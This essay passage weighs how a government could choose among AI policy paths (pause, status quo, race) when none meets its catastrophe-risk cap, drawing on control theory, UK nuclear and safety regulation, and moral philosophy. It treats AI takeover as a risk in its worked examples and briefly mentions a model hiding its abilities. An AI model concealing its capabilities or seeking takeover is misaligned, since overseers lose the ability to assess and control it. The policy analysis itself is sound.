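A government could set separate caps for disasters of different severity. It might allow a 1% risk of a disaster that kills at least 100 million people, but only a 0.1% risk of extinction. Suppose path A carries a 3% risk of such a disaster and a 0.1% risk of extinction, while path B carries risks of 1% and 0.4%. Path A exceeds the disaster cap by two percentage points, and path B exceeds the extinction cap by 0.3 points. But path A carries three times the permitted risk of disaster, while path B carries four times the permitted risk of extinction. Path B is therefore the smaller violation when measured by difference, and path A is the smaller when measured by ratio, although the two measures always agree when there is only one cap.

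The ratio makes sense if the government set the extinction cap ten times lower because it considers extinction ten times as bad. Dividing by the caps then weights each risk by the government's own judgment of the harm. But the government may have chosen the lower cap because extinction risks looked cheaper to reduce, or because a round number was easier to negotiate. In either case, the ratio doesn't reflect how bad the government considers each harm.

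The result also depends on how the dangers are divided. Suppose the government replaces its cap on dictatorship with separate 1% caps on dictatorship by a state and by a company, and replaces its cap on war with a 1% cap for each of two regions. If each risk divides evenly, A's risks of dictatorship and war become four 1% risks, all permitted. A's total excess falls from three points to one, while C's falls only to two, so A now has the smallest total excess although the dangers are the same. If the government halves the caps when it splits them, the old totals return, but A then breaks five caps instead of three. Anyone using these measures should therefore fix the list of dangers before seeing the options.

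### Putting extinction first

The government could rank its caps instead of adding up the excesses. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) describes a hierarchy common in engineering, with constraints on safety, efficiency and durability. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita, 2026) gives an exact rule for cases where no solution meets every constraint. The method minimises the violation of the higher-priority constraints, then minimises the violation of the lower-priority ones among the solutions that remain. It considers the ordinary objective, which here would be expected benefit, only after these two steps.

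Depending on the ranking, this procedure can select any of the three options:

| Order of priority | Selected |
|---|---|
| Takeover first | A |
| Dictatorship first | B |
| War, then takeover | C |
| War, then dictatorship | B |

The usual argument for ranking disasters is that some allow recovery. People can rebuild after a war but not after extinction. By that standard, a permanent dictatorship also belongs at the top, because by definition it never ends. If takeover and dictatorship share the top place, the government still has to compare those two. Considering only those two caps, it would choose A if it judged by the largest excess or the total excess, and B if it judged by the number of broken caps.

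A stricter kind of ranking depends only on whether an option meets each cap. Pavlasek, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints*, consider a spacecraft that can't satisfy all its landing constraints, for example because it is short of fuel. Their controller works down the list from the most important constraint for as long as it can satisfy every constraint so far, then chooses the best landing that satisfies those. They call a choice "blameless" if no alternative would have got further down the list. The definition assumes that the spacecraft can at least meet the top constraint. If takeover is at the top of the government's list, A, B and C all fail the first constraint, and the method ranks a 2% risk of takeover the same as a 6% one. To choose between them, the government has to measure how far each option exceeds the cap.

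Measuring violations by size brings back the problem that a strict ranking lets a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweigh any loss on a lower one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) ranks rules for a self-driving car, with avoiding collisions above making progress, and progress above staying in lane. It points out that a strict ranking prefers violations of 3.005 and 100 to violations of 3.006 and 2. If the first number in each pair were the percentage risk of takeover and the second the percentage risk of war, the government would accept certain war to reduce takeover risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

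Following the ranking here means accepting another catastrophe, which is harder to defend than giving up a huge benefit for a tiny reduction in risk, as the lowest-risk rule required in the previous section. The choice makes sense only if a takeover is at least 98,000 times as bad as the war. Someone who expects a takeover to mean extinction and who counts all future generations might believe that, but choosing A over B and C requires a much smaller ratio. If a point of dictatorship risk and a point of war risk are equally bad, A has the lowest weighted total whenever a point of takeover risk is more than 1.5 times as bad as either. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) works out which weights make a single weighted sum reproduce a strict ranking in a class of control problems.

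Halder and colleagues' remedy is to sort violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h might count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. Suppose the government sorts excesses into three bands: none, up to two points, and more than two. A and C are then tied on takeover and on dictatorship, and C wins because it meets the cap on war. Without the bands, the same ranking selected A. Fixed bands avoid the circular preferences that a simple margin of error can produce, but excesses of 2 and 2.01 points still fall in different bands. The width of the bands also implicitly sets how much extra takeover risk the government will accept to prevent a war, a trade that the ranking was supposed to rule out.

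### A brief severe danger or a long mild one

Violations can also differ in how long they last. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies whether someone controlling a system can keep it within a safe region. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies it to a lake surrounded by farms. From some starting points, even the most severe controls can't keep both the lake clean and the farms viable. The managers must then relax the constraints, find more effective controls, or change how the system behaves.

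If leaving the safe region is unavoidable, one can at least try to spend as little time outside it as possible. Doyen and Saint-Pierre introduced this measure in 1997, in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*. Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, write it in this form:

$$\min_u \int_0^T \mathbb{1}[x_u(t) \notin K]\; dt$$

Here u is a policy, x_u(t) is the state of the system at time t under that policy, K is the safe region, and T is the end of the period. The expression in the integral equals one when the system is outside the safe region and zero otherwise, so being just outside counts the same as being far outside.

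To apply this to AI, let the safe region be a yearly risk of catastrophe of at most 0.1%. One path carries a 10% risk for a single year, and another carries 0.2% a year for twenty years. After those periods, the risk on each path is negligible.

| | Brief and severe | Long and mild |
|---|---|---|
| Years outside the safe region | 1 | 20 |
| Largest yearly excess | 9.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Accumulated excess | 9.9 points | 2 points |
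| Total probability of catastrophe | 10% | 3.9% |

Minimizing the time of crisis means choosing the brief danger, even though it is more than twice as likely to end in catastrophe. The choice would be the same if the risk in that one year were 90%. This result could be used to argue for racing through the dangerous period as fast as possible, and it is a good reason not to use the measure for extinction.

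The largest yearly excess has the opposite fault. It would still rank the mild path as the smaller violation if the danger lasted a century, when the total risk would be 18%. Accumulated excess does better, but it doesn't count the first 0.1 percentage points of risk each year. It therefore ranks the mild path as the smaller violation for any duration up to 98 years, although from 53 years onwards that path is more likely to end in catastrophe. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, none of these measures improves on the total probability, which already reflects how severe the danger is in each year and how long it lasts.

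Time spent outside the safe region matters separately when being there is itself harmful. During an epidemic, for example, patients suffer every day that hospitals are over capacity. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) works out how to lower an epidemic's peak with an intervention of limited length. It also explains that, if the peak has to exceed hospital capacity, minimizing the peak may not minimize the total harm above capacity. For an explosively spreading new disease, though, preventing the health system's collapse may matter more than that total.

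Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, shows how the choice of measure can change the policy. Phosphorus from farms can turn a clear lake murky, but farmers need some to make a profit. When Martin forbids any loss to farmers and counts only the time the lake spends murky, the best policy cuts phosphorus as fast as possible to the lowest profitable level and keeps it there. When she allows losses and weighs their size and duration against the time the lake is murky, the best policy cuts phosphorus below the profitable level for a while so that the lake recovers sooner. How far below depends on the weights given to the farmers' losses and to the time the lake is murky, and these weights can't be derived mathematically.

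Enforcing a pause on AI could involve a similar choice, between five years of severe emergency powers and thirty years of milder surveillance. The first option would minimise the length of the crisis, and the second its severity. Halder and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle. Measuring only how far the car left its lane couldn't distinguish a manoeuvre that returned to the lane from one that didn't, so they combined distance and duration, with an adjustable weight on duration. They consider this weight easy to set for a car, but it would be much harder to set for emergency powers, partly because people disagree about how likely a government is to give them up.

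Permanent harms are another difficulty. In her first version, Martin gives an infinite cost to any course that fails to restore the lake and the farms by the end of the period. If a permanent dictatorship also had an infinite cost, A, B and C would be tied, like the Everest climbers' plans in the previous section. Counting only the years up to an end date avoids the infinity, but a dictatorship that fell on that date would count the same as one that lasted forever.

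### Whether any measure avoids comparing harms

One rule that avoids this problem treats an option as clearly better than another if it is at least as safe on every danger and safer on at least one. It can eliminate bad options, but it can't choose between A, B and C, because A has the lowest risk of takeover, B has the lowest risk of dictatorship, and C has less risk of war than A and less risk of takeover than B.

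To choose among them, the government has to compare harms. Counting broken caps treats every breach as equally bad. The largest excess and the unweighted total treat a percentage point of war risk as equal to a percentage point of takeover risk. A strict ranking accepts any increase in the less important harm in exchange for even a slight reduction in the more important one. If the government puts explicit weights on the harms, people can see the comparison and argue about it. The weighted total is then close to a penalty rule, except that it leaves out the options' benefits.

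The weights needn't be precise. Moving from A to C adds one point of takeover risk but removes half a point of dictatorship risk and one point of war risk. C is better if all three catastrophes are equally bad, but A is better if takeover and permanent dictatorship are equally bad and war is less than half as bad as either. Moving from C to B adds three points of takeover risk to remove half a point of dictatorship risk, which is worthwhile only if permanent dictatorship is more than six times as bad as an AI takeover. Few people are likely to think it is, and the rest can reject B without agreeing on how bad a war would be.

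## Temporary limits and duties to get back under the cap

The fallback rules so far choose from a fixed list of options. A government that can't meet its cap could instead accept a looser limit for a while, keep the cap as its goal, and use the time to look for a new option that meets it.

### Search first, then lower the standard

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described how people make choices of this kind in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people rarely know all their options and can't compare them perfectly, so they set a standard and take an option that meets it. He later called this satisficing. One of his examples is someone selling a house, who sets a minimum price each day and accepts the best offer above it. If no offer is high enough, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Standards tend to rise when good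 options are easy to find and fall when good options are scarce.

A government without an acceptable path can search for more paths or lower its standard, much as a seller without an acceptable offer can wait for more offers or ask for less. The government should search first, because it will have less reason to keep looking once it has lowered its standard.

A search for safer methods succeeded in British potteries. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 2001 document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that glazes made with raw lead compounds used to cause unacceptably high levels of lead poisoning. New glazes solved the problem. Some contained less lead, and others held it in a ground glass from which the body absorbs much less. Using them became normal practice and then a legal requirement. A looser limit on lead poisoning would have weakened the incentive to develop them.

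The government has to follow some path while it searches for a better one. In the running example, suppose the 5% risk of a pause is spread evenly over twenty years, at about 0.25 percentage points a year. If the government pauses for two years while it searches, that adds 0.5 points of risk. If it then finds a path with a further risk of 0.5%, the total is 1%, just within the cap. If it finds nothing, the pause continues and the total is still 5%. With an even chance of success, the average is 3%. The search is well worth making, but the plan breaks the 1% cap unless success is certain.

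### How far to raise the cap

If the search fails, the government could raise the cap just until one option passes. Starting from 1%, it would stop at 5% and pause AI development. This method always selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, because that option passes first as the cap rises.

Real limits usually move in round numbers. Suppose the government raises the cap c in steps of size s, stopping as soon as something passes. The temporary cap is then:

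$$c' = c + ks, \quad \text{where } k \text{ is the smallest whole number with } c + ks \ge \min_{a \in A} p(a)$$

A large step can let in options that nobody needed to let in:

| Step, in percentage points | Temporary cap | Selected | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Pause | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | Status quo | 6% |
| 9 | 10% | Status quo | 6% |
| 19 | 20% | Race | 20% |

A temporary limit of 10% allows both the status quo and a pause, and the status quo is then chosen because it has the higher expected benefit. The accepted risk is always less than one step above the lowest available risk, so small steps add little risk. With large steps, a stricter cap can again lead to a riskier choice. For example, a 1% cap that relaxes to 10% leads to the status quo, whereas a firm 5% cap leads to a pause.

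A 10% limit is easier to defend if nobody can tell a 5% risk from a 6% one, or if 10% is the lowest limit countries can agree on. But it also encourages people to take the first option that is good enough, which is what following Simon literally means. A government already on the status quo path would check that path first, find that it passes, and perhaps never examine the pause.

Raising the cap as little as possible has a different weakness, because the limit becomes whatever people can manage. Britain used to set limits this way for some hazardous substances in workplace air. Where scientists could identify a level with minimal risk to health, and employers could reach it, that level became the standard. For other substances, HSE explains, regulators set a maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control. Such a limit is almost certain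 to be feasible, but meeting it doesn't make workers safe, so the regulations also required employers to go as far below it as they reasonably could.

### Old plants above the limit

British safety regulators often have to deal with existing dangers that exceed their limits, and they have written guidance for these cases. HSE's tolerability of risk framework sorts risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable regions. The unacceptable region begins at a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 for members of the public and one in 1,000 for workers. An activity in that region must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are "exceptional reasons for the activity or practice to be retained".

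HSE says risks rarely reach these limits. In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of one in 1,000. Exceptions are manageable when nearly everyone already complies. HSE (2025) says it does not intend to change the framework's principles.

If nothing can bring a risk down to a tolerable level, HSE considers a ban. But it recognises that a ban does not fully deal with a hazard that is already widespread. After asbestos is banned, for example, someone still has to remove it from existing buildings before they are demolished. HSE also accepts that some work may briefly enter the intolerable region, as when emergency services are saving lives.

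The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same framework to nuclear sites. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes risks in the top region as "unacceptable unless there are exceptional circumstances". A plant may keep operating above a limit only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down or restricting its operations.

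"Reasonably practicable" here means, in law, that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but it starts from evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of ten for high risks. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so a factor of ten would have required an operator to spend up to about £10 million to prevent one.

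The same test can compare pause with status quo. Weighing risk against benefit without the test's added factor favours pause only if a catastrophe counts as a loss of more than 2,810 units, as in the earlier calculation. With a factor of ten, 281 units would be enough. The test therefore strongly favours safety, but unlike the lexicographic rule, it always weighs risk against benefit.

Most of the nuclear limits are guidance for inspectors, and only the limits on radiation doses are set in law. The duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, however, is legally binding at every level of risk. When a plant exceeds a limit, inspectors examine it closely and demand a plan, but it does not automatically have to close.

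### A temporary excess that lasts decades

Some of the waste from Britain's early nuclear programmes sits in ageing ponds and silos at Sellafield, in north-west England. The government considers some of these buildings an "intolerable" risk. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) explains that this makes risk reduction the overriding factor in decisions by the public body in charge. Workers have to remove the waste, because closing a full silo would not make it safe. Removal can raise the risk for a while, since they must break into old containment. If they leave the waste in place, the building decays and removal becomes harder.

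The largest problem is the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, which leaks about 2,100 litres of contaminated water a day, though Sellafield and its regulators believe the present leak poses a low risk to workers and the public. Workers retrieved 23 boxes of waste from the silo in 2023–24, and Sellafield hopes to reach 546 a year by the mid-2030s. The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns* reports that the target for emptying the silo has moved from 2046 to between 2054 and 2059. Between 2018 and 2024, Sellafield's dates for substantially emptying three of its four oldest stores slipped by 6 to 13 years. Cleaning up the whole site should take until 2125.

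The National Audit Office found that Sellafield was doing well against its short-term targets while its long-term dates were becoming harder to meet. It also found that Sellafield had no comprehensive measure of how much it had reduced the risk. An operator in that position can meet its targets for years without getting much closer to ending the danger. The later parliamentary report, however, found that Sellafield had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste.

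Delay also affects which remedy is best. ONR accepts that a modest improvement made soon can be safer overall than a larger one that takes years. Suppose a store carries a 0.5% yearly risk of a serious accident. One measure would halve the risk immediately, and another would cut it by 90% after eight years of construction. Over ten years, the quick measure leaves a total risk of about 2.5% and the slow one about 4.1%. The slow measure's total risk becomes lower only after about eighteen years. The operator should do both if possible.

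Dam owners can partly reduce the risk by lowering the water, an option that owners of waste silos lack. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE 2014) sorts its dams into five classes of urgency. Dams in the first class are almost certain to fail within a few years without intervention, or carry a very high risk for other reasons. The Corps calls the risk to life in the first two classes "unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances". Every dam in the first three classes must have a plan for interim risk reduction, which weighs the measures against the benefits that the dam would lose. Permanent repairs come later, and a dam may have to queue first for a study of the problem, then for a study of possible repairs, and then for the money to build them. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (FERC 2016) also provide for interim measures.

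This approach worked at Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky. Water was seeping through the foundations, so the Corps lowered the lake in 2007, finished a new underground barrier wall in 2013, and then let the lake rise again. Lowering the lake reduced the danger immediately, and the Corps knew how to make the dam safe. The dam's users also had a reason to press for the repair, because they wanted the water back. At Sellafield, by contrast, nobody loses an obvious daily benefit when the work runs late.

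Regulators are often stricter about new dams than existing ones. Australian guidelines have set the limit on yearly risk to the most exposed person at one in 10,000 for an existing dam and one in 100,000 for a new one. Designing safety into a dam usually costs less than adding it later, and a community can still decide not to build a new dam.

### Emergency doses and ordinary ones

Radiation protection standards set different dose levels for ordinary times and emergencies. Under the 2007 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, the ordinary limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year from planned sources. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects likely harm to health. In an emergency, authorities choose a reference level between 20 and 100 millisieverts. A dose of 100 millisieverts raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer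 by roughly half a percentage point. After the emergency, the range is 1 to 20 millisieverts a year in areas that remain contaminated, and the long-term aim is to return to about 1.

A reference level is less permissive than a raised cap. Authorities should not plan for doses above it, and they must also try to bring doses well below it. If a cap of 10% worked this way in the running example, the government could not choose the status quo simply because 6% is less than 10%. It would have to explain why it had not paused to reduce the risk to 5%.

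Japan used both kinds of number after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In March 2011 it raised the dose limit for emergency workers at the plant from 100 to 250 millisieverts. It withdrew the higher limit for most workers that December, after the government declared the reactors stable. For residents, it used 20 millisieverts a year to decide whom to evacuate and, later, as one condition for letting them return. Its goal of 1 millisievert a year had no fixed date. The workers' limit was easier to end because it was tied to a task that finished, whereas contamination of the land fades slowly and is expensive to clean up.

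### When the cost is unacceptably large

Conservation economists have a rule that allows permanent exceptions. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for living resources such as species. Below some population or area of habitat, decline may become irreversible, so society should keep enough of each resource to stay above that level. He expected this to usually cost little, like insurance against a very large loss. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Richard Bishop stated that society should keep to the standard unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

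This exception applies when meeting the cap would require a large sacrifice, as well as when meeting it is impossible. With a 5% cap in the running example, society could decide under Bishop's rule that pausing gave up too much benefit, and take the status quo instead. It would have no duty to get back under the cap, and could not do so if humanity went extinct.

Bishop thought economics alone could not determine when a cost is unacceptably large, because the answer involves fairness between generations. He had tried to support the standard with a rule from game theory, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. But in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (1991), he and Richard Ready showed that this rule can give opposite answers. Suppose saving a plant costs 1 unit, and a disease would cost 10 units if uncured. If the plant is a known cure but the disease may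 never strike, the worst loss is 1 unit with the plant and 10 without it, so the rule favors saving the plant. If the disease is already here but the plant may not cure it, the worst loss is 11 units with the plant and 10 without it, so the rule favors not saving it.

Someone therefore has to make a political judgement, and institutions can disagree. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then created a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, concluding that the dam was not worth finishing even though most of the money had been spent. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a spending bill. The fish survived. Biologists had moved some to other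 rivers and later discovered more populations.

The committee had to follow stated criteria and give reasons, but Congress could overrule it with an ordinary vote. Giving elected politicians the last word is justifiable because they answer to the people burdened by a strict standard, though they do not answer to the future generations who would lose the species. Elected politicians would also make the exceptions for AI, and if one led to human extinction, those future generations would never exist to object.

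### Keeping a temporary limit temporary

An expiry date is the most obvious safeguard, but it forces a change only if a safer option is available when the date arrives. If a government is on the status quo under a temporary 10% limit, expiry can return it to the pause, which carries a 5% risk. If it is already pausing and no option meets the 1% cap, expiry leaves it with no permitted option, which people who want to race could exploit. A temporary limit should therefore specify what happens if no option meets the cap by the expiry date. One possibility is to keep pausing under a renewed limit.

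Renewals can hide the total risk, as rolling limits do. Each two-year term of the pause adds only 0.5 percentage points of risk, but ten terms total 5%. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, warns inspectors about operators who keep extending a period of heightened risk because they have not finished the work needed to end it. It adds that a short duration must not be the only argument for accepting the risk, and that operators should not rely solely on numerical estimates or on averaging the risk over a longer period. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final version should appear in December 2026.

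The limit can also fall on a schedule, so that the government has to reduce the risk before the final date. A schedule of 10%, then 7%, then 5% would allow the status quo for the first two periods and require a pause in the third. But the government can meet the schedule by revising its estimates instead of reducing the danger, a serious problem when estimates are as rough as those for AI. Sellafield's difficulty in measuring progress suggests adding requirements that outsiders can check. For a pause on AI, these might set a minimum share of large data centres under inspection and a maximum number of chips that inspectors cannot account for.

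A tolerated danger can become the standard for later ones. HSE regards an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It based this criterion on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. This was a sensible way to find out what society would accept. But if a government accepted a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI because it had no better option, officials could later cite 5% as the level society had agreed to. To guard against this, the government should keep publishing the original cap and how far the risk exceeds it.

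The body that wants an exception should not be the one that grants it. At a nuclear site the operator must make its case to ONR, while auditors and members of parliament can criticise both the operator and the government. An AI company that judges exceptions to its own safety framework faces fewer outside checks. A government that grants itself an exception needs outside reviewers too, with access to secret information and permission to publish their conclusions. But reviewers can do little if the only alternative is more dangerous. Auditors at Sellafield can report that the work is late, but stopping it to punish the operator would leave the waste in the silo.

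Finally, somebody has to pay for the work that would make the cap feasible. Otherwise, a temporary limit only raises the cap until a set date. The Corps says it needs its queues because resources are limited, and a dam with a good repair plan can spend years in them. With AI, the work would include alignment research, ways to verify that other countries have paused, and inspections that can find hidden chips.

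### A danger nobody has built yet

The nuclear exception exists because some dangerous plants have already been built and shutting them down does not remove the hazard. ONR's policy is that new facilities should at least meet the limits that old ones sometimes exceed, and ONR expects good practice to bring the risk much lower. Superintelligence is closer to a new plant, so the exception would not justify building it above the cap.

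The comparison is less simple for a government that wants to pause, because a pause leaves chips, trained models and published research that secret projects could use. The 5% risk under a pause therefore resembles the risk from an old store of waste, which nobody can end by shutting something down. The exception could cover this remaining risk and impose a duty to reduce it through inspections and better security. The exception does not justify racing, which adds a new danger to the existing one.

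ONR allows short-term increases in risk, such as when emptying the silo raises the risk for a while before it falls far below where it began. The operator must show that it is always in control of the hazard. Under the draft principles, inspectors should also consider whether the operator could reverse the situation or otherwise recover control if something goes wrong. An advocate of fast development might argue that building superintelligence would follow the same pattern of risk. But developers cannot yet show that they would have this control over a system more capable than themselves. They also disagree about whether the risk would fall afterwards, whereas everyone at Sellafield agrees that waste is safer in a modern store than in a leaking silo.

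Unlike most temporary industrial limits, a temporary limit on AI can also allow a path that permanently changes which options are available, even if it is followed for only two years. Suppose the government chooses the status quo under a two-year limit of 10% and intends to pause when the limit expires. In those two years, companies train more capable models and other countries copy the methods. If a pause starting then would carry a 9% risk instead of the 5% it would carry now, the government will have worse options than it started with, even before counting any risk from the two years themselves. A pause usually keeps more options open because a government can end it later. This is a reason to prefer a pause as the temporary measure, even if one thinks its total risk is slightly higher than the status quo's.

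The scale of the risk is also different. ONR's limit for accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people is one in 100,000 a year. A 1% risk of human extinction over ten years is about one in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times more likely, and the harm would be far worse. Regulators developed their exceptions for harms that almost everyone survives and can learn from. Engineers have studied many dam failures and can measure seepage through a wall before it gives way. Nobody has such experience with superintelligence, so nobody knows which warning signs would appear or how long there would be to respond. Reviews during a temporary limit should therefore happen often, and reviewers should be able to tighten the limit without waiting for a new risk estimate if they find that inspectors have lost track of chips or that a model has hidden its abilities.

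## Whether the cap still forbids when it cannot be met

A government under a temporary limit keeps publishing the original cap and how far the risk exceeds it, as though the cap still applied. But perhaps the cap lapses when no option meets it, since it seems odd to say that a government ought to do what it can't. If the cap does lapse, that would affect what the government owes to everyone it leaves at risk, and whether a company can use the same reasoning to keep building.

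### The argument that the cap lapses

If someone ought to do something, they can do it, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". No available option meets the cap, so nobody can meet it, and therefore nobody ought to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that the principle is appealing because it seems necessary if moral judgements are to guide what people do.

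The argument treats the cap as one instruction, to choose a path with a risk of at most 1%. But one can also read the cap as a list of prohibitions: do not pause, do not carry on as now, do not race. A government can obey any one of these, and even any two. It just can't obey all three. Write O for "ought", C for "can", and P, S and R for pause, status quo and race. The argument now needs an extra step:

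$$O(\neg P),\; O(\neg S),\; O(\neg R) \;\Rightarrow\; O(\neg P \wedge \neg S \wedge \neg R) \;\Rightarrow\; C(\neg P \wedge \neg S \wedge \neg R)$$

The final claim is false, because the government must follow one of the three paths. Anyone who wants to keep all three prohibitions therefore has to reject one of the arrows. Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected the agglomeration principle, which says that a person who ought to do each of several things ought to do them all. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can" instead.

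Everyday examples support both answers. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can save only one, few of us would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. But a bankrupt still owes the money he can't repay. The rescuer didn't put anyone in the water, whereas the bankrupt took out the loan. This suggests that a cap that can't be met is more likely to still bind someone who created the risk than someone who merely can't remove it.

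### Who is unable to meet it

The two developers in the earlier example could meet a 1% cap by both pausing, but neither could meet it while the other raced. So whether the cap can be met depends on whether we ask about one developer or the pair.

The logicians Carmo and Jones, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes, distinguish facts that are fixed given what people have decided from facts that are fixed whatever people decide. If one developer has decided to race, the breach of the cap is fixed only given that decision, but an approaching asteroid too large to deflect would make the breach fixed whatever anyone decided.

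Someone who thinks the cap lapses can reply that only a decision-maker can have a duty, and two rival companies don't make decisions as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this view on which businesses and nations can have obligations, but only if there is, or should be, a central standpoint from which they decide. The United States and China have no joint body that decides how fast to build AI, but if they ought to set one up, then on this version its absence doesn't excuse them.

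A duty that two developers hold jointly also gives each of them something to do. A developer that can't meet the cap alone can still offer to pause if its rival does, and let outsiders verify the pause. Until it has tried this, it doesn't know that the cap can't be met.

Sometimes a member of a group has a good reason not to do her part. Alexander Dietz describes a small group that ought to save two strangers and can succeed only if everyone helps, but one member ought to save her own child instead. A government might be in a similar position if joining a worldwide pause would leave its citizens exposed to a hostile neighbour.

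### If every option is wrong

If the cap doesn't lapse, the government faces a moral dilemma and does wrong whatever it chooses. A much-discussed example is in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, or both will. She will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. Williams and Ruth Marcus argued from such feelings that moral dilemmas exist. By their reasoning, guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, and since Sophie's guilt would be appropriate either way, she does wrong either way.

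Critics answer that the appropriate feeling may be regret. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that Sophie should feel guilt and not just regret assumes that she did wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove. Owing something to the victims doesn't prove that she did wrong either. W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down.

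Feelings therefore don't settle whether the cap lapses, but Ross's point makes the answer matter less than one might expect, because both sides can agree that a government pausing at a 5% risk owes something to the people exposed. If the catastrophe is extinction, though, nobody will be left to give or receive an apology, so the government has to make amends in advance by being honest about the risk and paying for work that could lower it.

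Even if every option is wrong, the government still has to choose one. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that a rule is defective if it judges each act only by whether its own risk exceeds a fixed limit, because such a rule treats all forbidden acts alike. He proposes that in a forced choice between two otherwise equally good acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible. He then proves that no rule with a fixed limit can meet this requirement while also giving a verdict on every act, permitting some risky acts, and forbidding some acts that are not certain to do wrong.

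A rule that ranks wrongs first and uses benefits only to break ties satisfies all of these conditions, and the lexicographic fallback has the same structure when no path meets the cap. To justify such a ranking, Lee-Stronach suggests that the value of doing good can depend on not wronging anyone. For example, the happiness a society gains by torturing a child may count for little or nothing in favour of the torture. By the same reasoning, the extra benefits of racing would do little to justify the extra danger. But if pausing also wrongs people, its benefits are discounted too, so this justification is weaker when every option breaks the rule.

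### Duties that begin with a breach

A fallback rule can have moral force without cancelling the cap. The rule "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise" applies after someone has done wrong, but it does not permit hurting friends. Philosophers call this kind of rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations are hard to express in logic. In his example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, a man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These statements seem consistent, but the standard logic of obligation implies both that Jones ought to tell them he is coming, because he ought to go, and that he ought not to, because he isn't going.

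The cap has the same pattern. A government ought to keep the risk at or below 1%, and if it does, it ought to assure the public that the limit holds. If it doesn't, it ought to follow the fallback rule and admit that it has broken the limit. We need to be able to say all this without contradiction.

Carmo and Jones do it by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the man in Chisholm's story ought to go and say that he is coming, but given that he has decided to stay at home, he actually ought to say nothing. In the two-developer example, the pair ideally ought to keep the risk within 1% by pausing, but given that one is racing, the other actually ought to follow the fallback. The ideal obligation still holds, so the cap remains in force alongside the fallback.

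In their logic, people have an ideal obligation to do something only if some decision they could have made would make it possible. If even the best coordinated plan carried a 5% risk, nobody would have an ideal obligation to lower it to 1%, and the argument that the cap lapses would succeed. On this account, the cap can lapse because of facts that nobody could have changed, but not because of other people's choices. If the 5% risk of a pause comes from countries hiding chips that they could give up, the cap still applies to those countries.

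The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can follow both kinds of obligation, and it is unclear which should guide action. It suggests that there is only one kind, and that different obligations apply at different times. Chisholm's man ought to go until it is settled that he won't. Similarly, the duty to pause together would hold while a joint pause remained possible, and the fallback would apply afterwards.

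### The risk one imposes

So far the cap has limited the probability that the world suffers a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A different cap would limit the risk that each agent creates by its own acts. Write i(a) for the probability that the agent's own acts under option a cause the catastrophe. The two caps are:

$$\text{Risk the world faces: } p(a) \le c \qquad\qquad \text{Risk the agent imposes: } i(a) \le c$$

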